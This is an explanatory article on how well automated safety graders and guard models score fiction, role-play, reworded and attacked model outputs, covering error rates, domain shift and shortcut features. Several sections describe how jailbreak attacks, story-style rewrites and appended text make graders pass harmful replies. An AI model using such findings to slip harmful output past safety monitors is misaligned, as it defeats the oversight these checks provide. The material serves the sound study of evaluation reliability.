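# How well automated safety graders score fiction, role-play, mixed-language and fragmented text

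## What automated graders are and what their scores mean

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, produces text that its developer or an outside body considers harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, abuse of a minority or encouragement to self-harm. An evaluation can involve thousands of outputs, too many for people to read, so evaluators use automated graders for most of the work. A grader is any automatic system that gives a text a label or score for safety, toxicity or emotion. Websites use the same systems to moderate comments, and AI companies use them to filter training data and to block replies before a user sees them.

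Most graders were trained on social-media comments or on plain questions and answers. People also ask language models for short stories, talk to them in character, switch between two languages in one sentence and type in fragments. Whether a score still measures harm in such text depends on what it measured originally.

### From outputs to a reported rate

An evaluator collects a model's reply to each prompt in a set, and a grader scores every reply. If the score is a number, the evaluator picks a threshold and treats everything above it as harmful. The reported rate is then the share of replies either above or below the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's policies. Anthropic reports harmless-response rates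 for its Claude models and over-refusal rates, the share of harmless requests that a model turned down. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that runs a public safety benchmark, converts the percentage of violating replies into a grade. A system earns "Good" if it produces between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as a reference system.

Choices at every step of an evaluation affect the reported score. OpenAI built its test set around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. It also warns against comparing scores across system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change from one to the next.

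A score also depends on the rule for counting successes. Researchers who try to provoke a model into misbehaving report an "attack success rate", the share of harmful goals they got the model to serve. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and its rival 0.31. Even a perfectly accurate grader could not make those figures comparable, because the first method had 392 tries at each prompt and needed only one success, while the rival had a single try. A prompt with a 1% chance of drawing out a harmful reply on each try will draw out at least one in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

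### Four kinds of grader

A scoring service is a classifier hosted by a company, and anyone with access can send it text and get back a number. Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, became the standard one. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service still runs, but Jigsaw will end it after 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

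Perspective's training data came from online discussion. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model first trained on equal parts general web text and forum comments and messages, the latter from a store of about 4.6 billion. Jigsaw then trained it on 38 million records from the service's own traffic, which human annotators had labelled for toxicity. Those labels never quite matched the published definition, because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, the annotation scheme let a comment count as toxic for rudeness alone. They also report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of any input, so a chapter of a novel would be scored only on its opening lines.

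The score runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually set the threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, according to *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024). Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. Hardly any real collection of text has that balance, so a score of 0.7 usually doesn't mean a 70% chance that a text is toxic.

Developers can also train their own classifier by taking a small language model that has already learned general patterns of text and training it further on labelled examples (fine-tuning). Detoxify, the open alternative to Perspective that researchers use most, is a classifier of this kind. Its training data came from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, so it adopts Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Emotion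 classifiers are trained the same way with labels such as anger, fear and joy, again mostly on short social-media posts.

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in three sizes (Qwen, 2025), adds a third label, "controversial", for content on which safety policies differ. Its training set holds 1.19 million samples, some with human labels and some synthetic. The team had language models write the synthetic prompts from seed examples and keywords for each category of harm. It took unsafe replies from models without safety training, because safety-trained models rarely produce any. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and their votes reached an F1 (a measure of accuracy explained below) above 0.9 on a small human-labelled set. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on another guard model, describes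 synthetic training data as a standard alternative to human annotation. Guard models have thus learned from chat, including some generated entirely by language models.

An LLM judge is a general language model to which an evaluator gives a rubric and a text to grade. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes "LLM-based grading models" that check each completion against the relevant policy; the metric is called not_unsafe. Such a judge need not have been trained on safety labels, because the rubric defines harm. It learned from the broad mix of web pages, books and dialogue used to train any large model. That mix includes fiction, so an LLM judge might grade a short story better than a classifier trained on comments would, although its rubric may not mention short stories.

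### A grader's errors on 100 texts

Suppose that an evaluator runs a grader on 100 texts, 20 of them truly harmful, and gets the following invented result.

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Truly harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The prevalence, the true share of harmful texts, is 20%. The evaluator would report 23%, since the grader flagged 23 of the 100 texts. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that the grader passes as safe, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the grader flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 15 out of 23, or about 65%.

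Recall is the share of harmful texts that the grader catches, 75% here. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either one is low. In this table, F1 is about 0.70 for the harmful class and 0.92 for the harmless class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, 0.81 here, and is common for classifiers with many labels, such as emotion classifiers.

The reported 23% is close to the true 20% only because the 8 false alarms nearly cancel the 5 misses. If the same grader, with the same FNR and FPR, scores 1,000 texts of which 40 are harmful, it catches 30 and flags 96 harmless ones. Because a smaller share of the texts is harmful, precision drops to 24%, and the evaluator reports a rate of 12.6% when the true rate is 4%.

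Thresholds also shift these figures, even for graders that return labels instead of numbers. The largest Qwen3Guard model reaches an F1 of 82.8 (out of 100) on the prompts of ToxicChat, a benchmark of user conversations, if "controversial" counts as safe, and 68.9 if it counts as unsafe. On Aegis, another benchmark, counting "controversial" as unsafe raises the F1 from 76.0 to 91.4. This is probably because the two benchmarks draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

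All of these measures depend on someone knowing which texts are truly harmful. Human coders usually make that judgment, and researchers measure how well the coders agree using statistics that account for chance. Other models can also supply the labels. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark used to compare 18 guard models, takes its labels from a majority vote of three large language models. It uses human reviewers only when none of the models on the winning side can quote verifiable evidence from the text. An F1 score on that benchmark measures agreement with those three models, which is weaker than agreement with the facts.

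### Register and out-of-genre text

In linguistics, a register is a way of using language that belongs to a situation, such as fiction, chat, legal prose or speech. Register is separate from topic. A crime novel, a court judgment, a news report and a threatening message can all mention a stabbing and may share much of their vocabulary, but they have very different purposes and could do very different harm.

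Text is out of genre for a grader if its register was rare or absent in the data used to train and check that grader. An angry forum comment is typical for Perspective but slightly unusual for a guard model trained on prompts and replies. A forty-turn role-play is unusual for both. Text can also be out of genre in a subtler sense if the training data contained some of it but nobody measured the grader's errors on it separately.

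### Validity, reliability and robustness

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users think it measures. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that an earlier version of Perspective gave the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a toxicity score of 32%, but only 3% when the speaker was a French man. Neither sentence is rude, so the difference between the scores must come from something else.

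Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent gradings of the same text agree. Perspective also had reliability problems, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a re-scoring of *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used set of text openings for testing language models, in which about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the text had not changed.

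Perfect reliability is easy to get, but it doesn't guarantee that a grader's verdicts are correct. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran four safety graders at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word, so a second run should return the same verdicts. Their test set held 100 replies, half of them harmful by the majority vote of three human annotators. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, passed 25 of the 50 harmful replies as safe.

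A robust grader is consistent when the text changes in ways that should not affect the score. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the replies as storytelling, then had people label them again. The new labels all matched the originals. The grader that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models, missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% after the rewrite. The set had only 50 harmful replies, so these rates amount to 6 and 18 misses, enough to show a problem but too few to measure its size precisely.

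Social scientists have dealt with such questions for decades, since ideology, democracy and media bias are no easier to observe directly than toxicity. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from political science that separates four levels. The first is the background concept, the loose cluster of things that people mean by a word such as "harmful". The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that ties the word to something observable. The third is the instrument, such as a grader with its threshold, and the fourth is the measurements. A score can go wrong between any two levels. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of defining an unsafe reply as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus". A grader could apply that definition without error, and the result would still be worthless as a measure of safety.

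Machine-learning researchers mostly validate a grader by comparing its scores with the labels in a dataset. In Wallach and colleagues' framework, this is one narrow test among several. Scores should also resemble those from already validated measures of the same concept (convergent validity) and differ from scores for other concepts (discriminant validity). In the framework's example, a measure of text that demeans social groups should not simply track negative sentiment.

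They also insist that an instrument found valid in one context may not be valid in another, so users have to examine it again each time. A grader's scores can therefore be valid for a given population of texts and a given purpose, but it makes little sense to call the grader itself valid. Nogara and colleagues ran Perspective on German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and on machine translations of them into English. The median toxicity was 0.132 for the German and 0.012 for the English. Machine translation may soften insults, but they found the same bias in Wikipedia summaries, which contain few insults. A threshold that works for English tweets would therefore remove far too many German ones.

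Using a grader for a new purpose can reduce its accuracy as much as using it on a new kind of text. Hartmann and colleagues review a study that compared Perspective's scores on tweets by members of the US Congress with human coding of political incivility. Even the best threshold gave an F1 of only 0.33. Political incivility overlaps with toxicity, but politicians can also be uncivil in polite language.

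Guard models' scores also depend on the kind of text they grade. On Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the guard model WildGuard has an F1 of 86.4 on users' prompts, 69.9 on models' final replies and 59.6 on the reasoning models write before replying. Final replies and reasoning contain nearly the same share of unsafe items (45% and 46%), so prevalence cannot explain the ten-point gap between their F1 scores.

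Even within one evaluation, a grader may be fit for judging one system but not for comparing two. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems each give harmful replies exactly half the time and the grader grades 80% of each system's replies correctly, but makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Their figures imply that, out of 100 replies from system A, it catches 38 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly flags 8 others, for a reported rate of 46%. From system B it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, for a reported rate of 60%. B therefore looks considerably more dangerous, although the true rates are equal. They propose measuring and publishing the grader's error rates separately for every system. If one system answers in plain prose and the other in character, a single accuracy figure for the grader can't show whether the gap between their reported rates is real.

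## Domain shift when a grader meets text unlike its training data

Domain shift is a difference between the texts a grader learned from and the texts people later run it on. It takes two forms, which are easier to separate with some notation. Let x be a text and y its correct label. Then p(x) describes how often each text turns up, and p(y | x) describes which label a given text should get. A grader learns to approximate p(y | x) from its training examples, and the approximation is usually good only for the kinds of text that were common in those examples.

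In a covariate shift, the distribution of texts, p(x), changes, but the rule for labelling them, p(y | x), stays the same. Eiras and colleagues deliberately created such a shift by restyling replies as stories, which human annotators labelled the same way as the originals.

In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same words can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. A request for a colleague's home address is ordinary if it comes from an office manager posting a parcel, and alarming if it comes from someone the colleague has blocked. According to Stanford's AIMS Lab, *CASE-Bench*, a benchmark by Guangzhi Sun, Xiao Zhan and colleagues, pairs each of 450 harmful-looking queries with a safe context and an unsafe one, and about 21 people labelled each of the 900 combinations. Community norms can also affect what counts as harmful. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation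 of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) study GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. They count dismissive language as toxic if it could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome, but accept harsh criticism of the code itself as long as it stays professional.

Covariate shift and concept shift often occur together. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) draw nearly the same distinction in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*. Their "selection bias" means that the training texts differ from the new ones in topic or in the share of abuse, and their "task formulation bias" means that the two sets of labels rest on different definitions. A grader affected only by covariate shift needs more varied examples, which can be labelled with the old guide. After a concept shift, the guide is wrong too, and someone has to decide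 what should count as harmful in the new setting.

### From a benchmark score to a new kind of text

Evaluators rarely spell out why they trust a grader on text that nobody checked it on. The reasoning usually amounts to this:

1. The grader agrees with human labels on a benchmark.
2. The new texts resemble the benchmark.
3. The grader's errors do not depend on register.
4. So its scores are valid for the new texts.

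The assumption that new texts resemble the benchmark can partly replace the assumption that a grader's error rates stay constant across registers. If the new texts match the benchmark in every respect that affects the grader, its error rates carry over even if they differ in other registers. Short stories don't much resemble comments, so an evaluator who grades them with a classifier built for comments has to assume that its error rates stay constant.

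The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true. The benchmark measures errors against its own definition of harm, which is the wrong definition after a concept shift. The reported rate can also be wrong even if error rates stay constant, because harm may be rarer in the new texts than in the benchmark.

### Agreement with humans on the benchmark

Published graders usually come with good agreement figures, but some of these figures are inflated. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) describes a re-examination of two leading hate-speech models of the late 2010s. One model's developers had extracted features from the training and test sets together. The other's had duplicated examples of the rarer class before splitting the data, which raises F1 because copies of the same post can land in both sets. Both models lost around 30 points of macro-F1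 (on a scale of 100) when tested on a different dataset.

*LLMs and Finetuning* (Nasir, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tests how well hate-speech classifiers transfer between datasets. The team built classifiers on two language models, LLaMA and Vicuna, training each classifier on one of nine datasets and testing it on the others. For every test dataset, the best classifier trained on a different dataset reached an F1 of at least 0.95. These scores don't show that the transfer problem is solved, because the fine-tuned versions of both language models had already seen 1,000 examples from each of the nine datasets, including the one used for the test. Reviewers objected to this overlap between training and test data and found the scores implausible for such a subjective task. The team also reports that within three months, after software updates, it could not reproduce its own results.

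An accurate overall score can also mislead, because it averages over easy and hard cases. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained a classifier on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labelled "toxic" or "normal", and tested it on tweets from two other datasets. Its macro-F1 on the tweets was high, at 0.90, but the results for individual classes of tweet look very different.

| Class of tweet | Number in the test set | Share graded correctly |
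|---|---|---|
| Abusive (general) | 27,150 | 94% |
| Hateful | 4,965 | 62% |
| Racist | 1,976 | 35% |
| Sexist | 3,430 | 26% |
| Normal | 53,851 | 96% |

General abuse makes up 72% of the offensive tweets, and normal tweets outnumber the offensive ones. The classifier could therefore miss three quarters of the sexist tweets with hardly any effect on the average.

Both kinds of shift seem to have contributed. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko sorted the texts by topic with a program that groups words that tend to occur together. Topics specific to Wikipedia, such as sources, deletions and page layout, accounted for 58% of the normal Wikipedia comments but only 21% of the normal tweets. When they removed the normal comments on these topics from the training set, accuracy rose on every class of tweet and did not fall on Wikipedia. Covariate shift was therefore part of the problem, but the improvement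 was small, from 26% to 30% for sexist tweets and from 35% to 40% for racist ones.

Differing definitions probably explain part of what remained. The Wikipedia annotators judged whether a comment was likely to make someone leave a conversation. The racist and sexist labels also cover tweets that misrepresent a minority or defend xenophobia, and people can do both politely. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko add that the Wikipedia data contain few examples of abuse against particular groups. When they tripled a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments of the same kind, the average accuracies stayed the same.

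### Resemblance to the benchmark

Researchers typically measure the effect of domain shift by training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another. Yin and Zubiaga's review collects such studies from 2018 to 2020. Older neural networks lost more than 30 points of macro-F1 when tested on a different hate-speech dataset from the one they were trained on. BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers fine-tuned for the task, lost between 2 and 30 points.

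The four datasets in the BERT comparison all came from Twitter, so a change of register cannot explain those losses. The datasets differed in how researchers searched for tweets and what they asked annotators to mark. One study in the review represented each class of each dataset as an average of its words and found that "hate speech" in one Twitter dataset was far from "hate speech" in another. Sets of tweets can differ this much from each other, so there is little reason to assume that they resemble sets of stories.

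Benchmarks also contain far more abuse than ordinary text. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko cite an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of randomly collected tweets are abusive. In a dataset built by the researchers who made that estimate, abusive and hateful tweets make up about 37% of everything outside the spam category, because the researchers deliberately searched for them.

Newer models transfer better, but the problem remains. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tested classifiers built on language models of several sizes, and the larger ones did better on unfamiliar datasets. In the same study, the shortcut of training only a simple final layer, with the language model itself left unchanged, lowered the best model's score by under 2 points on familiar data but by up to 7 on other datasets.

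*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes progress on unseen domains as limited. It fine-tunes a language model on instructions for many hate-speech tasks at once, and the result is competitive with, and often better than, the best specialised classifiers. *PersonaHate* (2026) calls poor transfer a common failure of hate-speech detectors and tries to reduce it with synthetic training data. One of its models reaches an F1 of 70.9% on one benchmark and 89.8% on another. The benchmarks use different labelling schemes, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar text alone.

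*When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of 14 languages, notes that what counts as hate speech depends on context and that human annotators perceive it differently from one setting to another. A larger model may not solve this problem. A better model can close the part of the performance gap that comes from unfamiliar wording, but when two definitions of hate speech conflict, someone has to tell it which to apply.

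Guard models also do worse on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one version of Qwen3Guard scored 91.0% on public test prompts but 33.8% on newly written ones, while a Granite Guardian model's score fell by only 6.5 points.

### Whether errors stay constant across registers

Constant errors would make resemblance unnecessary. The evidence is mostly against them, although there are exceptions.

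Rahman and colleagues ran Nemotron-3-Super, a language model with 120 billion parameters, on 898 human-labelled GitHub conversations. It graded all 696 non-toxic conversations correctly but caught only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. Its overall accuracy was 89%, but an evaluator who relied on it would report a toxicity rate of 11% when the true rate was 22%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the misses to the implicit forms that toxicity takes on GitHub, where a condescending code review is more typical than an insult. An evaluator could not have predicted these misses from a false negative rate measured on a forum full of open insults.

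*Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool from the research organisation RAND, tests LLM judges by altering texts in ways that should change the score and in ways that should not. In preliminary experiments with four judges and four benchmarks, covering safety, persuasion, misuse and the behaviour of AI agents, no judge was reliable across all the benchmarks. Superficial changes, such as to formatting or length, caused some of the failures.

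By contrast, *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports a guard model that was almost as accurate on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones. The model checks whether an AI agent working on websites has complied with a policy. The researchers trained it on four kinds of website task and tested it on a fifth, repeating this until each kind had been the unfamiliar one. Accuracy averaged 90.8% on the unfamiliar tasks and about 93% on the familiar ones. The model was always judging whether the agent's steps fitted the policy, so this looks like a nearly pure covariate shift. When a classifier moves from Wikipedia comments to racist tweets, the question changes along with the texts.

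### Graders on the replies of attacked models

Attack success rates also depend on a grader's verdicts. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) compared four graders' verdicts on the replies of attacked models with 6,642 human labels. They expected three sources of error. A grader checked on one model's replies may misclassify another's, because models write differently. Some categories of harm are harder to judge than others, and subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. Attacks can also distort a model's output until it hardly resembles the harmful replies in a grader's training data.

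The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, both directly and through four automated attack methods. The grader from the StrongREJECT benchmark scored every reply, and people labelled only the replies it flagged as harmful. Labels ran from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counted as harmful. Labellers judged whether the model had complied, so a reply could still count as harmful if its instructions would fail in practice, or if it largely complied but recast the request as fiction. The team labelled 2,370 replies itself and hired labellers for the other 4,272. In a check of 90 hired assignments, the team agreed with the harmful-or-harmless verdict 95% of the time.

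The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages look swapped, since 1,437 is 21.6% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably right, because the paper also states that the number of replies falls as the harm rating rises from 1 to 5. If so, nearly four out of five replies that the first grader flagged were harmless.

Schwinn and colleagues tested four other graders (Aegis-Guard, Llama Guard 3, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier) on a subset of 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each pairing of model and attack. Guessing would be right half the time on this subset. The graders' average accuracy was barely better, and the paper gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

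Changing the score threshold would not have made these graders accurate. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For JailJudge on replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

Accuracy also depended on which model had written the reply. On direct requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly graded 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Replies from smaller models were slightly harder to grade overall, and accuracy varied between categories of harm. The evidence for output distortion, where an attack garbles the reply, is weaker, because Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests were among its hardest to grade even though no attack was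 involved.

Part of the poor accuracy probably comes from how the team selected the replies. Every harmless reply in the set had already been misjudged by one grader, and graders tend to misjudge the same texts. Schwinn and colleagues found that on replies the other three graders had all got wrong, one grader's accuracy dropped from 54% to 17% and another's from 59% to 30%. Their set is therefore full of hard cases. If an attack produces 1,000 replies and 900 are plain refusals that any grader recognises, a grader that gets those right and guesses on the other 100 will be about 95% accurate overall. A grader can thus score near chance on flagged replies and still reach the high agreement that developers report on ordinary benchmarks.

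The study also provides little evidence about missed harm, because humans saw only the replies that the first grader had flagged as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues chose this design because most attacks fail and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget. Measuring the graders' false negative rates on such text would require labelling a sample of the unflagged replies too.

Flagged replies are still the ones that make up a published attack success rate, so false alarms among them do real damage. Schwinn and colleagues propose a simple correction:

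corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

If a grader counts 80% of attempts as successes and only a quarter of the replies it flags are harmful, the corrected rate is 20%. In one example with the smallest model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction. That attack tries many variations of a request, which gives it many chances to trigger a false alarm.

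The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful replies that the grader missed. In the earlier invented example of 100 texts, it would move the estimate from 23% to 15%, further from the true rate of 20%. Precision also depends on prevalence, so a figure measured on one model or attack can't be used for another.

Schwinn and colleagues also advise evaluators to collect several flagged replies to a request before they count the attack as successful. If a quarter of flagged replies are truly harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five flagged replies is harmful is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. Errors on the same request are probably correlated, so the real figure would be lower.

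They also propose keeping only the 41 requests on which the graders were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70%. They chose those requests using the same data on which they measured the gain, so some of it would probably disappear on new replies. A benchmark of requests that are easy to grade also leaves out the kinds of harm that graders grade least accurately.

### A classifier that moved from human to AI-written fiction

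Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) got better results on unfamiliar text in *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, a study of how language models handle setting in stories. The classifier they used has nothing to do with safety. It puts each sentence into one of five categories, including space that a character moves through, space that conveys a mood, and no space at all. It was trained on fiction by human authors, and the team wanted to run it on 8,000 stories, half in English and half in German, written by four language models.

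To check the classifier first, two annotators labelled 600 sentences from the AI-written stories and settled their disagreements by discussion. The classifier matched the settled labels on 78.0% of the sentences. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.725. The two annotators' kappa with each other before the discussion was 0.736. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.785, compared with 0.82 on human-written fiction in English and 0.85 in German.

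The loss was small, and the conditions were favourable. Both sets of texts were stories, and the annotators applied the same five definitions to the old and new sentences. The process also did not reward a model for producing sentences that the classifier would misclassify, whereas an attack on a safety-trained model can.

Mistral 3.2 was the exception, with accuracy falling to 62.7% on its German stories, compared with 82.7% to 85.3% for the other three models. Each figure is based on only 75 sentences, but chance alone would not readily produce a 20-point gap. Mistral sometimes wrote ungrammatical or incoherent sentences, most often in German. The annotators labelled these "no space", but the classifier, trained only on well-formed prose, tended to assign them some kind of space. This inflates the amount of setting it finds in Mistral's stories relative to the other models', and Rohrbacher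 and colleagues advise caution with the Mistral results. The problem did not show in the overall accuracy of 78.0%, only when they broke the figures down by model and language.

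## Shortcut features that graders score in place of content

A shortcut feature is a surface cue that correlated with the label in a grader's training data but isn't part of what the label means. For example, insults are common in abusive comments, so a grader can do well on comments by scoring insults, but then flag a wife's affectionate "you silly old fool". Shortcuts help explain why error rates change between registers, because a cue can correlate with harm in comments and be unrelated to it in short stories.

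### How training produces a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, stars were at the top right or bottom left and moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position instead of shape. The training pictures could not have ruled this out, since position and shape both gave the right answer every time.

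Early toxicity data offered a similar opportunity. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, examined a Jigsaw classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, then

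P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

In the training data, a comment containing the word "gay" was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. The classifier therefore made fewer errors in training when it raised the score of any comment containing the word. The data had too few harmless uses of the word to correct this, and the classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

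Classifiers also learn to treat rude words as a sign of toxicity. For *ToxCCIn* (2021), Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues collected 8,000 online comments that few human raters had found toxic but that contain words common in toxic comments, such as "stupid", "idiot" and "damn". One such comment warns other readers not to take a troll's bait. These comments made up just over half of the harmless examples in a larger set. A standard BERT classifier trained on part of that set wrongly flagged about 33% of the harmless comments in the rest, even though its training data included many harmless uses of these words.

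### Why ordinary tests miss shortcuts

Developers usually test a grader on texts held out from the same collection as its training data. The cue is correlated with the label in those texts too, so the test can't distinguish a grader that learned the shortcut from one that learned the intended rule. On Dixon and colleagues' ordinary test set of 31,866 comments, the biased classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.960, slightly higher than the 0.959 of a less biased version.

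A cue that goes with harm in one genre may not do so in another. Consider a hypothetical grader that flags every text containing an insult. If 85% of toxic comments and 5% of harmless ones contain an insult, the grader has a false negative rate of 15% and a false positive rate of 5% on comments, which would look good in a published table. But if characters insult each other in 60% of the harmless chapters of a set of crime novels, its false positive rate on those chapters is 60%. It would also miss nearly all scam letters that are courteous.

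Shortcuts can also distort scores more as a model becomes safer. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports Perspective's scores for language models' continuations of given openings. For a standard model, "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations and 4.1% of the flagged ones. For a model trained on data that the researchers had filtered to remove toxic text, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged continuations. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear. Filtering probably made real toxicity rarer and so lowered Perspective's precision, with many of the false alarms falling on text about one group of people.

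### Two tests that expose a shortcut

An evaluator can test for shortcuts by changing the surface of a text while keeping its content, and checking that the verdict stays the same. A grader that calls everything safe would pass this test, so the evaluator also needs to change the content while keeping the surface, and check that the verdict changes.

Dixon and colleagues put about 50 identity terms into sentence templates to make 77,000 test phrases, half of them toxic. With these phrases, a tester can vary the identity term and the content separately. Replacing "gay" with "tall" in a friendly self-introduction should not change the toxicity score, but it should rise if "gay" stays and the introduction becomes a declaration of hatred.

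Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, ran the first test on five commercial moderation services, from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI. They used about 35,000 sentence pairs, with a term for a minority in one sentence and its majority counterpart in the other. Most minority terms raised the hate score, and terms for LGBTQIA+ people did so in every service. Terms for Latin American people often lowered it. The differences were larger in harmless sentences, probably because the other words in a hateful sentence already push its score close to the maximum. HateXplain, a hate speech dataset that supplied some of the sentences, shows the likely origin of the bias. In that dataset, 85% of the sentences that contain a neutral word for a minority are labelled "hate speech".

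The audit also found the opposite error, in which the services missed harmful text that lacked the cue. Perspective missed 21% of the toxic texts in Civil Comments, where hate is mostly explicit, and 75% of those in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset in which hateful statements rarely contain slurs. Amazon's service missed 8% and 52%. The researchers masked words, recorded how the score changed, and found that words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" had lowered the scores of hateful sentences. Two of the researchers also reviewed about 2,000 wrong verdicts. Neutral sentences with an identity term accounted for 27% of the false alarms they read from Microsoft's service and 6% of those from Perspective, whose developers had been working on this bias since 2017.

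LLM judges and guard models show related faults. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests two kinds of change to the policy that a judge receives. Changing the policy from strict to lenient flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, as it should, but merely moving the exceptions to another place in the text flipped 6% to 9%. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, finds that some judges go by the apparent task instead of the reply. For example, one grader passed a reply that translated a message glamorising smoking, apparently because translation looks like a harmless task.

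### Flip rates on unchanged replies

Rewriting a text to change its style can also change its content. To avoid this, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, left every reply unchanged and added a fixed piece of text before or after it. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of attacks on language models. Six of the added texts were meant to make a harmful reply sound safe, and three to make a refusal sound dangerous.

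Eight graders judged each reply with and without the additions. One was a list of refusal phrases. Two were guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The other five were LLM judges: DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus, Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-4o-mini with each of two rubrics.

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when a text is altered in a way that should not matter. Zhou and colleagues count only verdicts that were correct before the alteration, so every flip is a new error. Graders can also change their verdicts when the text stays the same, even at temperature zero. To measure this, the researchers had most of the graders score the original replies three times. They call the share of replies that did not get the same verdict all three times the noise floor. A flip rate is weak evidence that an alteration affected the verdicts unless it is clearly above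 that floor.

The floor is a fairly strict standard because three runs are 1.5 times as likely to produce a disagreement as two runs. If a grader calls a given reply unsafe with probability p on each independent run, the probability that three verdicts don't all match is 3p(1 − p), and the probability that two verdicts differ is 2p(1 − p).

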